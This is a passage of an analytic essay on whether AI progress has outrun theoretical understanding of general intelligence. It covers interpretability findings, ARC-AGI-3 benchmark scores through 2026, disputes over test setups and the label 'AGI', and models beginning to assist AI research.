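The best evidence that this is real understanding is a successful prediction. If a model reasons with things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new patterns undid most of the improvement.

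Nobody designed this workspace, and it wasn't obvious that a transformer would develop one. The researchers don't claim to have found the whole structure that the theory attributes to the brain. Signals in the brain travel back and forth between regions, whereas each step in a transformer passes through the layers only once. The lens works poorly in about the first third of the layers and finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Most of what the model represents lies outside the workspace.

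The work has had some outside scrutiny. Stanislas Dehaene, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, and Lionel Naccache questioned the team while it was still writing, and the report changed partly in response. They describe this exchange in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The tutorial *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but not the whole study.

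Researchers can now identify some of the concepts a model is using, and change its behaviour by altering them. They still can't explain step by step how a large model writes a long proof, or say which of its parts any general intelligence would need. The global workspace theory dates from the 1980s. If it turns out to be part of a correct theory of general intelligence, people had that part long before they had language models, but didn't need it to build them.

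### How much people have built

If models are still far from general intelligence, these gaps in understanding show only that people can build something short of it without a theory. ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is one measure of how far models have come. Players get no instructions and have to explore each game, work out the goal and plan how to reach it, but people can solve all the games.

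The score depends on efficiency as well as success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the benchmark compares a model's action count with that of the second-best of ten first-time human players, and squares the ratio. If the person needs ten actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The squaring penalises models that succeed by trying everything.

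| Date in 2026 | Model | Official or standard setup | With the company's own kind of setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.37%, later revised to 0.50% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

(The launch figure was for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The revision, in April, put Claude Opus 4.6 first. The GPT-5.5 figure is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the one for Opus 5 from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).)

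A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the test setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised older material, which raised the score nearly fivefold. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, considers such general-purpose settings fair if the company reports them clearly, but he does not consider it fair to use software designed for the benchmark.

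GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with other companies' models. The standard setup lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The comparison with March is less exact because the testing arrangements may have changed, but any changes are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%.

Some of the earlier progress may have come from practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It even scored lower than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in an unfamiliar way, which is the kind of weakness Marcus would expect.

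Astra's methods are harder for Marcus and LeCun to dismiss. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact models of how they worked, wrote the rules as logical statements and created its own shorthand for planning. A trained neural network produced these symbols and world models as the games required, without anyone building them in separately. Marcus could still say that this shows why symbols matter, and LeCun could say the same about world models.

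Many earlier advances on these benchmarks also used search. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the refinement loop as the main development of 2025. The loop is a guided search in which a system repeatedly uses feedback to improve a program for a single task.

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it doesn't claim that Astra has this ability. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* reports that Lukas Donkers, one of the developers, said before Astra's result that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, although a low score would be good evidence against it. Astra's result therefore removes one strong reason to say that general intelligence doesn't exist yet, but it doesn't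 show that it exists.

People disagree about what to call the result. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. OpenAI made no such claim, and Huang has a commercial interest in making it because NVIDIA sells AI chips. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, prefers the term "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman at some things and unreliable at others.

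Later tests suggest the unreliability is still serious. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a set of long tasks from 11 fields such as chip design, finance and law. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed only 12% of the tasks, and Astra completed 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). Every model scored zero in law. SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, but filters don't explain most of the failures. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the top model on a test of reliable recall scored 54 on a scale from −100 to 100.

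Current models therefore fall short of general intelligence, but they are closer to it than most people would have thought possible for systems that nobody can fully explain. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was below 1% in March, so it would be unwise to treat 12% as a lasting limit.

### The order has reversed

In the original scenario, the improvement cycle comes before general intelligence. What has happened is closer to the reverse. People trained broadly capable models on chips from an ordinary industry full of human workers, and those models now help to design chips and carry out AI research. OpenAI even said that GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. (Post-training is the later part of training, which shapes how a model behaves once it has learned to predict text.)

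This supports the general idea behind the fourth premise. If companies reach general intelligence by improving present methods, they will very probably do so before anyone has a full theory of it. Deutsch could still be right that something essential is missing, but people have built a much wider range of things without his theory than his argument would lead one to expect.

People have built capable AI models without understanding general intelligence, but by a different route from self-sustaining hardware and software improvement. They use guided methods and human text, and they still direct the process. This doesn't confirm the scenario, because the improvement loops came after the capable models and depend on them. It also doesn't refute the claim that a blind search could succeed, since nobody has tried one on anything like the necessary scale.

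The new order also makes the fourth premise harder for a blind search to satisfy. Even a search 100,000 times as efficient as evolution would have to wait about 64 years if computation grew only 1.4-fold a year. Before it finished, researchers would have decades to study working models, increasingly with the models' help. Building something first can be the quickest way to understand it. Carnot developed his theory long after Newcomen's engine, by thinking about engines that already existed, and the Jacobian lens similarly required a trained model to examine.

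The premise that AI could be built before general intelligence is understood would be much easier to satisfy if general intelligence has no compact theory. Sutton's view that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down suggests that people may only ever explain parts of them. In that case, even a search that took a hundred years to produce AI would succeed before full understanding, but only because full understanding would never arrive.
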